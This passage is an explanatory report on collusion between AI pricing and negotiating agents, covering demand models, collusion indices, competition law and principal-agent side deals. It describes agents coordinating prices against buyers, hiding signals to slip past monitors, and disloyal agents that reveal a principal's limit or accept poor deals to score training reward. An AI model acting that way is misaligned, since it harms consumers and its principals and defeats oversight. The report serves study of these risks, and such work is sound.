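# Collusion between AI agents from different vendors, and what transparency can do about it

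## Agents, principals, vendors and the price benchmarks

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone and has some freedom to choose its own steps. Most agents in this field run on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with tools that let it change a price, place an order or make a phone call. People and firms now give these agents commercial work in which their own interests conflict with someone else's. Economists and regulators worry that the agents will coordinate at consumers' expense where they should compete or bargain. This can happen in two different situations.

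In the first, four hardware shops in one town sell similar drills. Each owner has an agent set the price every morning and instructs it to earn as much as possible over the long run. Each agent can see what the other three shops charged the day before. Suppose the four agents settle on prices well above competitive levels. Every shop earns more, and the people who buy drills pay the difference. The buyers have no agent acting for them, and the owners have little reason to look into how their agents arrived at prices that benefit them.

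In the second, a traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's agent over a room. The IT company Cognizant built a demonstration of such a deal and describes it in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026). The traveller has a highest price she would pay, the hotel has a lowest price it would take, and neither wants to reveal its limit. Suppose the limits are 200 and 120 dollars. Any price in between is better for both sides than no deal, but within that range every dollar one side gains comes from the other. If the two agents coordinate, the traveller's agent might reveal her limit of 200 dollars and then accept a price of 195, in which case she loses with her own agent's help. The hotel could also lose, if its agent accepts 125 dollars for a room the traveller would have taken at 160.

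### Who acts for whom

The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. In the first situation the principals are the four shop owners; in the second they are the traveller and the hotel. The terms are much older than AI, and a homeowner, for example, is the principal of an estate agent. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares the arrangement with the French mandate, under which one person gives another the power to do something in their name, and the other may not act beyond that power.

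In practice, an AI agent gets a written instruction, often a short one, rather than the kind of mandate a person can take on. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an economics experiment with pricing agents, Lee (2026) told each agent that it was the pricing manager of one firm and should maximise the firm's cumulative profit over the long run. The instruction also gave the number of competing firms, the unit cost and the range of allowed prices, but it did not mention undercutting, coordination or what rivals might do. The agent works out how to reach the goal its principal sets, so the principal can end up with a pricing strategy he never chose.

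A vendor is a company that supplies an agent, and a single agent often has more than one. Amazon's Seller Assistant, which helps independent merchants run their shops on Amazon's site, is a good current case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, reports that in September 2026 Amazon gave it a lasting memory of each seller's business, including pricing patterns, and let it keep watching stock and prices after the seller logs off. It can then prepare changes or make them. Anthropic supplies the underlying model, Claude, and is the model provider. Amazon builds and runs the finished product and is the tool vendor. The merchant who switches it on is the deploying firm and the principal. (Amazon also owns the marketplace on which all this takes place, which gives it an interest of its own.)

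Amazon says that a person still approves actions before they happen, and that sellers accept the assistant's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. If that figure is roughly right, the seller's approval is a fairly weak check on the assistant's influence over prices.

The layers make the phrase "different vendors" ambiguous. Two rival merchants might buy pricing tools from different companies that both build on the same model, so the same model would choose both merchants' prices. A single product can also use models from more than one vendor. Amazon earlier described Seller Assistant as drawing on its own Nova models as well as Claude. Its September 2026 announcement mentions only Claude, and Rijo notes that Amazon has not said whether Nova is still in use. A merchant would have trouble finding out which model sets a competitor's prices, and may not be sure which one sets his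 own. CNA's *Amazon rolls out new agentic AI for third-party sellers* reports that any seller can use Seller Assistant free of charge, so direct competitors may well be running the same tool.

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes how sellers across much of the economy already rely on learning algorithms, often far simpler than modern AI, that repeatedly adjust prices as new market data come in. Language models can negotiate prices as well as set them.

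On the consumer's side, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and others are rolling out agents that shop for users, though some retailers are reluctant to let them in. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, can phone businesses for paying subscribers, and that Meta says Muse has more than 10 million users in total. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist recounts how Muse found him a cheaper internet plan and then offered to call his provider and ask for the retention team, which can offer discounts to customers about to leave. If an AI system answered that call, it would be an example of the second situation.

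Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company ran, in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and none went back to its human for approval once bargaining began. Anthropic says it does not think real deployments should work this way. All the agents came from one provider, which will be less common in open markets. Clubic, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, partly because they will increasingly face agents built by competitors.

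### A market with four sellers

To tell whether agents have raised prices, we need to know what prices would have been without coordination. This is hard to establish in a real market but can be calculated in a simulated one, and the market in Lee's experiment will be the running example. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues introduced its two-seller version in 2020 to study simpler pricing algorithms. Lee extended it to four sellers so that models from four providers could compete in one market. Whether mixing them lowers prices depends on which models are in the mix.

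Each of the four sellers offers one product and chooses a price, all at the same moment. Making a unit costs 1. Every buyer takes one of the four products or buys nothing, and the share of buyers who choose seller *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Each product gets a score that rises with its quality *a* and falls with its price *p*. A seller's share of buyers is its own score divided by the sum of all four sellers' scores plus a score for buying nothing. Quality is 2 for every seller. The value of buying nothing, *a*₀, is 0, which makes its score 1. μ, which measures how different the products look to buyers, is 0.25. If μ were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy from the cheapest seller. The larger μ is, the more customers a seller keeps when it charges more than its rivals. A seller's profit per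 round is its margin times its share, (*p* − 1) × *q*.

The rest of this report uses two benchmark prices. The Nash price, which is 1.33 here, represents competition. It is the price at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. At that price, each product scores about 14.5, and each seller serves 24.6 percent of buyers and earns 0.0815. The monopoly price, which is 2.05 here, maximises the four sellers' joint profit, and each seller then earns 0.2011.

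Lee computes both numerically, but a little calculus shows why they are so far apart. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on every sale but loses some customers, mostly to the other three sellers. With logit demand, the gain and the loss cancel when the margin equals μ divided by the share of buyers who do not buy from that seller: 0.25 / 0.754, or 0.33. When all four raise their prices together, customers have no cheaper seller to switch to, so the group loses only those who stop buying. Coordination therefore removes most of what restrains a single seller. The margin that maximises joint profit is μ divided by the share of buyers who buy nothing: 0.25 / 0.237, or 1.05.

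| | All four at the Nash price | All four at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |

Consumer surplus is what the products are worth to buyers beyond what they pay for them. Moving from the first column to the second lowers consumer surplus by 0.66, while the four sellers together gain 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is value lost from sales that no longer take place, because more than a fifth of the buyers have dropped out of the market.

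Prices in an experiment usually land somewhere between the two benchmarks, or outside them, so researchers need a scale. The collusion index, written Δ, is the share of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, and πᴺ and πᴹ are the profits at the two benchmark prices. Suppose all four shops charge 1.60. Under the demand formula, each earns a profit of 0.143, so Δ = (0.143 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.51. The sellers get about half of the extra profit at a price only a little over a third of the way from 1.33 to 2.05. The first increases above the competitive price add the most profit, so a modest overcharge can be well worth sustaining.

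The index can mislead because it measures profit, which falls when prices rise above the monopoly level. If all four shops charged 3.00, hardly anyone would buy, each seller would earn about 0.03, and the index would be roughly −0.4. That value could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition, even though customers would be paying more than a cartel would charge. Lee therefore reports a second index, which applies the same scale to prices.

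### Why a high price is hard to hold, and what repetition changes

All four sellers prefer the monopoly price to the Nash price, by 0.20 to 0.08. That does not mean they will charge it. Take one shop and allow it just two prices, the high one of 2.05 and the low one of 1.33. Its profit depends on how many of its three rivals have gone low, and the demand formula gives these values:

| Rivals charging the low price | Profit at the high price | Profit at the low price |
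|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The low price earns the shop more in every row, so it should charge that price whatever it expects the others to do. If its rivals keep their prices high, it can take most of their customers by charging less. If they have already cut their prices, staying high leaves it with almost no customers. The other three shops can make the same calculation, so all four charge the low price and earn 0.08 when they could have earned 0.20. Customers benefit, because they pay less. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both get longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

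A seller gains even more by choosing its undercut price more carefully. In Lee's example, a seller that drops its price to 1.50 while its rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

All of this assumes that the sellers set prices only once. Shops compete every day, and a price today can depend on what rivals did yesterday. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard case with two sellers. Each starts at the high price and keeps it as long as both charged it in the previous round. After any cut, both switch permanently to the Nash price. This strategy is called grim trigger.

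In the example of the four shops, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round instead of 0.20, but only 0.08 instead of 0.20 in every later round. After two rounds it is still slightly ahead, with a total of 0.42 against 0.40. After three it is behind, with 0.50 against 0.60, and the gap keeps widening. A seller that cares enough about later rounds will therefore hold its price out of self-interest, even if it has not promised to.

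A seller's discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. A seller with a weight near 0 takes the 0.34 and accepts what follows, but above some critical value, holding the price is more profitable. If all sellers knew which round was the last, they would all cut their prices in that round because they would have no future profit to protect. The last round's outcome would then be certain whatever happened earlier, so they would have no reason to hold the price in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lee's agents are told only that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds, and most shops don't know how long they will be competing either.

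Repetition makes a high price possible but not inevitable. Four sellers that charge 1.33 every day are also in a stable position, since none of them gains by changing its price alone. Many prices in between are stable too, provided the sellers are patient enough and each expects the others to respond to a price cut. The theory does not predict which of these prices the sellers will settle on. Two markets with identical costs and customers can end up with quite different prices, depending on where the sellers start and how they respond to one another.

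## What counts as collusion between agents

Suppose the four drill shops have charged 1.60 for a month, when the Nash price is 1.33. Whether their agents colluded depends on how the price came about and on who gained and lost from it. The price alone is not enough to show collusion, because all four agents might be bad at finding the most profitable price.

In this report, agents collude when they act for separate principals, each follows a strategy that depends on what the others do, the participants gain together, and a loss falls on someone whom one of the agents serves or should be competing for. In the drill market, the shops gain and the buyers lose. In the hotel booking, the loser is the traveller, who is one of the principals. Whatever the traveller loses on price goes to the hotel, so the joint gain has to come from something else that both agents pursue. For example, if their vendors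 trained both agents to close as many deals as possible, a quick deal at 195 dollars is a success for both at the traveller's expense.

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. The requirement of separate principals excludes a firm whose own agents work together. If one company owned all four shops and charged 2.05 in each, buyers would lose as much as they would to a cartel, but the company would be a monopoly with no rivals to coordinate with.

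*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives an example of high prices without strategies that depend on each other. Sellers can lobby the government for a minimum price above the competitive level. If they succeed, they all charge more, but no seller's price depends on a rival's. The joint gain matters because a shop can also hurt buyers by undercutting its rivals until they close and then raising its price. Its strategy depends on theirs and buyers end up paying more, but the rivals are harmed too.

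If collusion didn't require a loss, useful cooperation would count as collusion. For example, the two agents in the hotel booking might discover that a late check-out costs the hotel 5 dollars and is worth 30 to the traveller, and include it in the deal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion between AI agents as cooperation in an undesired manner, but doesn't specify who has to object. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* starts from a common definition in which competitors coordinate for their own benefit and harm third parties. That definition covers harm to the people who buy drills, but not to the traveller, who is a party to the deal.

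### Explicit, tacit and concealed collusion

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts collusion by how the agents coordinate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote it at Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The law firm Lander & Rogers summarises the paper for businesses in *Competition law and agentic AI*.

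In explicit collusion, the agents discuss their strategy openly. For example, one shop's agent might write to the other three and propose a price of 2.05. Anyone who monitors the messages has a good chance of catching this. But Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, since that would encourage them to coordinate in ways that are harder to see. Tacit collusion needs no messages. Each agent observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its increases, and concludes that competing hard won't raise its profits.

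Reid and colleagues call the concealed kind steganographic, after the practice of hiding one message inside another. Agents can hide a signal in their choice of words or topic, or in the size or timing of a bid. Because a price can also be a signal, this kind can be hard to tell apart from tacit collusion. A useful test is whether the signal means anything beyond its commercial effect. A shop that charges 1.37 because a final 7 means "raise prices tomorrow" is sending a message, unlike a shop that makes a market move by charging 1.60 and waiting for others to follow.

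The paper defines algorithmic collusion as agents finding a way to coordinate that serves their own goals but breaks the rules of the place where they meet. A marketplace operator can use that definition. But in an open market without shared rules, the same conduct would not count as collusion, so the definition used here refers to the loss instead.

In 2016, competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke set out four scenarios that differ in what the people and the software each contribute. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) restated them in *AI and collusion* (March 2026).

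| Scenario | In the drill market | Position in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic collusion | The owners agree on 2.05 and use software to carry out and police the agreement | Illegal |
| Hub-and-spoke | The shops give confidential data to one pricing tool, which recommends or sets their prices | Can be illegal, even if rivals exchange information only through the tool |
| Predictable agent | Each shop's algorithm follows price increases and punishes cuts in ways its rivals can foresee | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
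| Autonomous systems | Each owner asks only for maximum profit, and the agents learn to coordinate | The same test applies, but no owner intended to coordinate |

In a classic case of collusion, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

The two classifications are independent. Agents that nobody told to collude could still coordinate through open messages, coded messages or prices alone. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. If pricing agents did this unprompted, their owners would know as little about it as they would about tacit collusion, even though the agents had exchanged messages.

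### What only looks like collusion

Poor learning can keep prices high. The simpler pricing algorithms in this literature mostly use Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is, usually charges the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. It updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged, so a low estimate for a competitive price can persist long after it stops being accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows how two such algorithms can become linked. When both are slow to learn what the competitive choice is worth, charging high prices together looks better to each of them. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the term "spurious" collusion, coined by Calvano and colleagues, for high prices among algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish a rival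 for an earlier price cut.

Giving the algorithms better information helps to tell the two apart. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports an experiment by Asker and colleagues with short-sighted algorithms. When these could also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. If rivals would punish a price cut, a seller would have no reason to make one even if it knew more about the alternatives.

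Agents may also share a bias. Suppose all four shops run the same model, which has learned from its training data that drills sell for about 1.60. Prices will be high and nearly identical, although no agent is responding to another. To check, an experimenter could put one of these agents among three sellers that charge 1.33. If it keeps charging 1.60 and losing customers, its price never depended on the others. Reid and colleagues treat correlated behaviour as a separate failure. They describe shopping agents that all switch to one seller after a small price cut. That seller may then raise its price, which sends them all to the next one.

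A disloyal agent can harm its principal without help from the other side. Lander & Rogers point out that a shopping agent may favour products of the company that runs it. A careless agent can do similar damage. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware, then corrects the limit to 10,000 during negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new one. The seller's agent has only bargained, but it would be colluding if it had offered the buyer's agent something in return for not checking.

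Collusion and honest cooperation are easy to confuse if one compares the outcome with no deal. At 195 dollars, both the traveller and the hotel do better than they would without a deal. The relevant comparison is with what a loyal and reasonably competent agent would have got for her. If that is 160 dollars, she has lost 35.

### Strategies or prices

Harrington treats collusion as a property of the sellers' strategies, which exists when firms use "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme." Under such a scheme, a seller that keeps its price high can expect its rivals to do the same, and a seller that cuts its price can expect them to respond in a way that reduces its profit. Grim trigger is the harshest version, but milder ones exist. For example, if the only possible prices are 2.05 and 1.33, a shop could charge 2.05 when everyone charged the same price in the last round and 1.33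 when they did not. Suppose all four drill shops follow this rule and start at 2.05. A shop that cuts its price gains about 0.07 in that round. In the next round all four charge 1.33, and the shop earns 0.12 less than it would have earned at the high price. Because all four have now charged the same price, they return to 2.05 in the following round.

Harrington compares such a scheme to a self-enforcing contract. It only works if the threat is believable, so punishing must be in the punishers' own interest. On this account, a shop that charges 2.05 whatever its rivals do is not colluding, although its customers pay the same price. Many economists agree. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes Calvano and colleagues, who insist that high prices alone are not collusion, but then questions whether threats are necessary.

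Keppo and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a raised price harms consumers whatever process produced it. They look for collusion by checking whether prices settle down and how far above the Nash price they are. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also calls any price above the competitive level collusive, but acknowledges that collusion in the narrow sense requires several firms to sustain the price jointly.

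Much of the disagreement is about what an investigator can find out. Harrington argues for looking at strategies because software, unlike a manager's mind, can be inspected. If a learning algorithm's code does not reveal its strategy, an investigator can feed it data and see what prices it sets. Keppo and colleagues reply that large language models are opaque even to the firms that use them, so measuring outcomes is the only feasible diagnosis for now. I think that goes too far, because an investigator can show a model a rival's price cut and record the price it sets next without understanding how the model works inside.

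The argument in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) is stronger when an investigator has only the market's records. The paper gives the example of a seller who flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or an honest one, and the coin picks the honest one. The paper's test would clear this seller. The paper argues that no test using only observable data could condemn the seller for what the collusive algorithm would have done.

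The right remedy also depends on why prices are high. Better algorithms will bring prices down if the cause is that the algorithms learn badly, but if the sellers are using rewards and punishments, better algorithms may only make the scheme more reliable. The definition used here therefore keeps Harrington's focus on strategies, but it requires only that the strategies depend on each other, not that they include an effective punishment.

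### Hard cases

Sellers who hold a high price but rarely punish undercutting may still be colluding, because a threat of punishment that works never has to be carried out. The absence of price wars is therefore weak evidence against collusion. To test for such a threat, researchers force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to cut its price in each of 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, whose prices had settled about two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both sellers then returned to their old pricing pattern, after about five rounds on average. The rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when the researchers forced a seller to *raise* its price, so the fall after a cut need not be punishment. In 914 pairs, every possible combination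 of starting prices led back to the same pattern, so the return would have followed any disturbance and need not be forgiveness. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best possible departure would have earned a seller 17.5 percent more on average, and prices stayed high because neither seller had discovered this.

Harrington's definition would exclude these sellers because their response does not make undercutting unprofitable. A definition based on prices would include them. The definition used here also includes them, because each seller's price depends on what its rival charged in the previous round, and the high price depends on the particular partner. When the researchers matched sellers that had trained in different pairs, most of the price increase disappeared. This collusion is fragile, because a seller with a better algorithm would break it. *Mitigating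 Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies a similar reward-and-punishment analysis to language models, where researchers can also examine whether the agents reason about the risk of a price war.

Economists also disagree about whether a punishment must cost the punisher anything. A shop that responds to a rival's price cut by setting whatever price now earns it the most is acting as any competitor would, yet the prospect of that response still slightly discourages the cut. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests that where punishment costs the punisher nothing, investigators may need another sign of collusion, such as sellers passing up an obvious short-term gain from cutting their prices.

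Sellers whose prices drift above the monopoly level may not be gaining from it. Four drill shops that all charge 2.50 earn 0.13 each, still more than the 0.08 they would earn under competition, so this is collusion if their strategies depend on each other. At prices above roughly 2.71, each shop earns less than it would under competition. Because this hurts the sellers as well as the buyers, it makes more sense to call it a shared failure than collusion, though a regulator who cares about buyers should still want to stop it.

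Now suppose the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent settle on 160 dollars after a single exchange, to save effort. They are just careless if each would have stopped there whatever the other did. But if each stops pressing because the other does, their strategies depend on each other and both gain by finishing early. It is harder to show that either principal lost anything, since a principal may prefer a decent price now to a slightly better one after two days of haggling. The loss is clearer if the agents skipped terms that would have helped both sides, such as the late check-out. A quick deal is not collusion without evidence that a loyal agent would have done better for one of the principals.

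Whether two shops that buy the same pricing tool are colluding depends on what the tool does. If it sets each shop's price from that shop's own costs and ignores competitors, any similarity in prices comes from the shared method. If it pools the shops' confidential data, this is the hub-and-spoke scenario. The CMA warns that a business may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody told it so. A tool that responds to competitors' prices but uses only public data falls in between. Two copies of it could settle on a high price and sustain it by responding to each other. This would be tacit collusion, even though the shops' owners may not know they share a supplier.

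### Why competition law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts now read this as a ban on agreements to limit competition, and they look for a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) covers agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices". The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 also covers concerted practices. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but they never settle on terms. This can happen, for example, after one rival has told another what it plans to charge.

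Harrington describes a sequence in which firms communicate, adopt collusive strategies and then charge high prices. American law targets the communication, while the strategies and prices are legal in themselves. He quotes Judge Stephen Breyer's explanation that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors are likely to react. Collusion is also hard to prove from prices alone. If one shop raises its price and another follows, the first may have invited the second to collude, or both may be paying more for their stock. Judges cannot directly know what the managers intended, so they look for signs that the firms communicated.

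They also consider "plus factors", which Baer (2023), a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, describes in *Written Testimony of Bill Baer* as conduct that is hard to explain unless the firms coordinated. Learning algorithms may show few of these factors. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies algorithms that can reach seemingly coordinated outcomes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its models lack many of the usual plus factors, including attempts to communicate and actions against a firm's own interest.

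Tacit collusion is the main thing this approach leaves out. The US Supreme Court described it in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". The gap mattered less when only a few firms in a concentrated market could collude tacitly. Baer worries that pricing algorithms will keep prices high in markets where the number of sellers used to prevent tacit collusion.

Harrington thinks the owners of such algorithms would not be liable under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Each owner adopted the software independently and did not foresee that it would collude, so the owners had no common understanding. He doubts that courts would accept that two programs could have one. He also cites lawyers who disagree, arguing that programmers can design the software to comply with the Act. He answers that compliance would only mean not sending messages, so agents that coordinate through prices alone would still comply.

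Explicit and concealed collusion fit the law better because both involve communication, even when it is in code. It is less clear whether agents' messages can create an agreement between owners who didn't know about them. Lander & Rogers explain that in Australia a statute attributes an agent's conduct to its principal when the agent acts within its authority, but that the cartel rules still require a contract, arrangement or understanding between competitors, and how they apply to AI agents is untested. In the UK, the CMA can instead use a market investigation to remedy harm from coordination without first proving that the businesses reached any understanding.

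None of this helps the traveller much, because she is a consumer rather than a competitor of the hotel, and one inflated room price does not restrain a market. If her agent helped the hotel to overcharge her, her complaint is about what the agent and its supplier owed her.

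## Collusion between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent

The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent have no common interest in a high price, unlike the agents of rival shops. If her agent helps the hotel anyway, either it is acting on something other than her interest, or its vendor built it so badly that it helps the hotel without getting anything in return.

When a traveller's AI agent books a room through a hotel's agent, she can end up with a worse deal in four ways. The hotel may pay her agent's vendor. Both vendors may reward their agents for closing deals, whatever the price. Her agent may tell the hotel the most she would pay. Or a booking platform and its hotels may exploit the same weakness in how her agent chooses. Four studies from 2026 are relevant, and none of them shows two opposing agents striking a side deal unprompted. Three show only disloyalty, where an agent fails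 its principal without coordinating with anyone. The fourth is a simulation in which others exploit a shopping agent that takes no part in the scheme.

### What loyalty has to pay

The economic theory of side deals comes from Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal in 1986. Tirole considers a principal, a worker and a supervisor who can see more of the worker's performance than the principal can. In his example, the supervisor is an engineer who samples the worker's output for faulty pieces. If the engineer earns the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, and the principal gets honest information for a salary. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best by hiding the faults and sharing what this earns them. In the simplest version of the model, the engineer's reports then become worthless and the principal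 would be better off not hiring him.

A purchase can have the same structure, with the buyer's agent in the engineer's position. Suppose a supplier quotes a firm 10,000 dollars for a server, and the firm's agent discovers that the supplier would accept 9,000. If the agent keeps quiet, the supplier gains 1,000 dollars. This is the stake, the most the supplier would give up for the agent's silence.

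A hidden payment usually loses some of its value on the way, for example because the parties have to disguise it. Tirole added this loss to the model in 1992. If a transfer keeps 60 percent of its value, the supplier can give up the whole 1,000 dollars and the agent's side will receive only 600. The agent therefore stays loyal only if an honest report pays at least 600 dollars more than silence:

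$$R \geq k \times S$$

Here *S* is the stake, *k* is the share of a transfer that survives, and *R* is the extra reward for loyalty. With a reward of 600 dollars, the firm keeps 400 of the 1,000 it saves. If transfers lost nothing, the reward would have to equal the entire saving. If they kept only 20 percent of their value, 200 dollars would be enough. So the firm benefits from anything that makes side payments lose more of their value, even if it can't stop them.

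In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's model, the loss depends on the size of the stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is, and how much he dislikes risk. Rewarding only one kind of report makes the supervisor's income uncertain, and a cautious supervisor wants compensation for that. One who doesn't mind risk needs no extra pay. For example, if the firm's agent finds a saving like this in three purchases out of ten, the firm can pay 600 dollars for each honest report and cut the flat fee by 180 dollars per purchase, which leaves the average payment unchanged. A vendor with millions of customers is close to indifferent to this risk, so the firm may not have to pay much extra for its agent's loyalty.

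As Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out, the principal of a risk-neutral supervisor could let him keep the profit. For example, the vendor of the buyer's agent could promise the firm a server for 9,500 dollars and keep whatever it saves below that. Any discount it gave up in return for a bribe would then reduce its own profit. But the firm needs to know what price to fix, which is partly what it wanted the agent to find out. Competing offers from several vendors would help it set that price.

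### When the other side pays the vendor

An AI agent owns nothing, so a supplier can't bribe it with money as it could bribe an employee, but the supplier can pay the agent's vendor. For example, a hotel chain might offer the vendor a referral fee for each booking, and the vendor might then change the agent's instructions or training so that it books that chain more often. The agent would need no information about the fee, and its messages to the hotel wouldn't mention it.

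Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take forms other than money, because a bribe that comes to light is evidence of a side deal. He gives the example of a defence contractor that hires a civil servant it used to deal with, and can always say it hired the person for their talent. A hotel group could share customer data with a vendor or buy the vendor's front-desk software, and either would have an innocent explanation. A duty to disclose who pays an agent would catch a referral fee more easily than a favour like this.

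The timing of a payment also affects what evidence it leaves. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment in advance for not looking. A referral fee can be the second type. If the hotel chain pays the vendor and the vendor's agent stops searching for cheaper rooms, the agent can truthfully tell the traveller that this was the best room it found, leaving no false report for her to discover later.

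Courts don't enforce hidden side deals, so in Tirole's account these deals depend largely on the parties dealing with each other repeatedly. He suggests that organisations respond by keeping such relationships short, for example by rotating staff or bringing in outside consultants. This remedy works poorly for AI agents. A traveller may book one hotel a year, using an agent that has no memory of the last booking, but the vendors of her agent and the hotel's agent may deal with each other in thousands of bookings a day. Starting a fresh agent for each booking doesn't end the relationship between the vendors. She would have to change vendors, which helps only if the new one has no similar arrangement.

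American estate agents are a useful human precedent. For decades, the seller of a home typically paid both their own agent and the buyer's agent a percentage of the price. On a 400,000-dollar home, a buyer's agent with a 3 percent commission earns 12,000 dollars, and loses 300 of it by talking the seller down by 10,000. The National Association of Realtors, the main trade body, also required seller's agents who advertised a home on the shared listing services to offer the buyer's agent a commission. Home sellers sued, arguing that the rule kept commissions high, partly because buyers' agents could steer clients away from homes that offered low commissions.

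In October 2023 a federal jury in Missouri found the association and several brokerages liable for a conspiracy among competitors and set damages at about 1.8 billion dollars. The association settled in 2024 for 418 million dollars without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to keep offers of commission off the listing services. The sellers who sued objected to what they had to pay, and the case did not depend on whether any buyer's agent had betrayed a buyer. An AI vendor that takes fees from hotels could create the same conflict of interest without any conspiracy among competitors for a court to find.

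### When both agents gain from closing

An agent can also fail its principal without any payment from the other side, if it is rewarded for closing a deal rather than for getting a good one. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, measured this using nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, including about 3,300 in which estate agents sold their own homes. After adjusting for differences between the homes, they found that the agents' own homes sold for about 3.7 percent more than the others and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer.

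On a $300,000 home, 3.7 percent is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price after splitting the commission with his firm would earn about $167 more by holding out for that extra amount, which would take another week or more of work. When he sells his own home, he keeps nearly all of the $11,100. Pushing a client to sell quickly is disloyalty rather than collusion, since the seller's agent can do it without the buyer's agent's help. But the buyer's agent also gets paid only if the sale goes through, so he has little reason to slow it down.

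Training can give AI agents a similar incentive. Developers score an agent's behaviour and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the traveller would pay up to 200 dollars for a room, the hotel offers it for 195, and her agent scores 1 point for a booking and nothing otherwise. If the agent keeps bargaining, it has a 90 percent chance of getting the room for 160 dollars and a 10 percent chance of losing it. Bargaining is therefore worth 36 dollars to her on average, and accepting is worth 5. But the agent would score 0.9 on average by bargaining and 1 by accepting, so training would teach it to accept. To reverse this, the vendor would have to add about a third of a point for every 100 dollars the agent saves below her limit.

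If the hotel's vendor scores its agent the same way, each agent can reward the other just by agreeing. The training score serves as the payment and costs neither side any money. As before, this is collusion only if each agent concedes because the other does.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows that judging agents by the deals they close can be misleading. Its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 negotiation scenarios on topics such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A simulated principal gives the agent a limit, information to keep private, and a range of terms it may accept only after asking. To succeed, the agent has to reach an agreement within the limit where one is possible, and walk away where none is, without breaching its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. A fixed program plays the other side, so differences in the results come from the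 agent.

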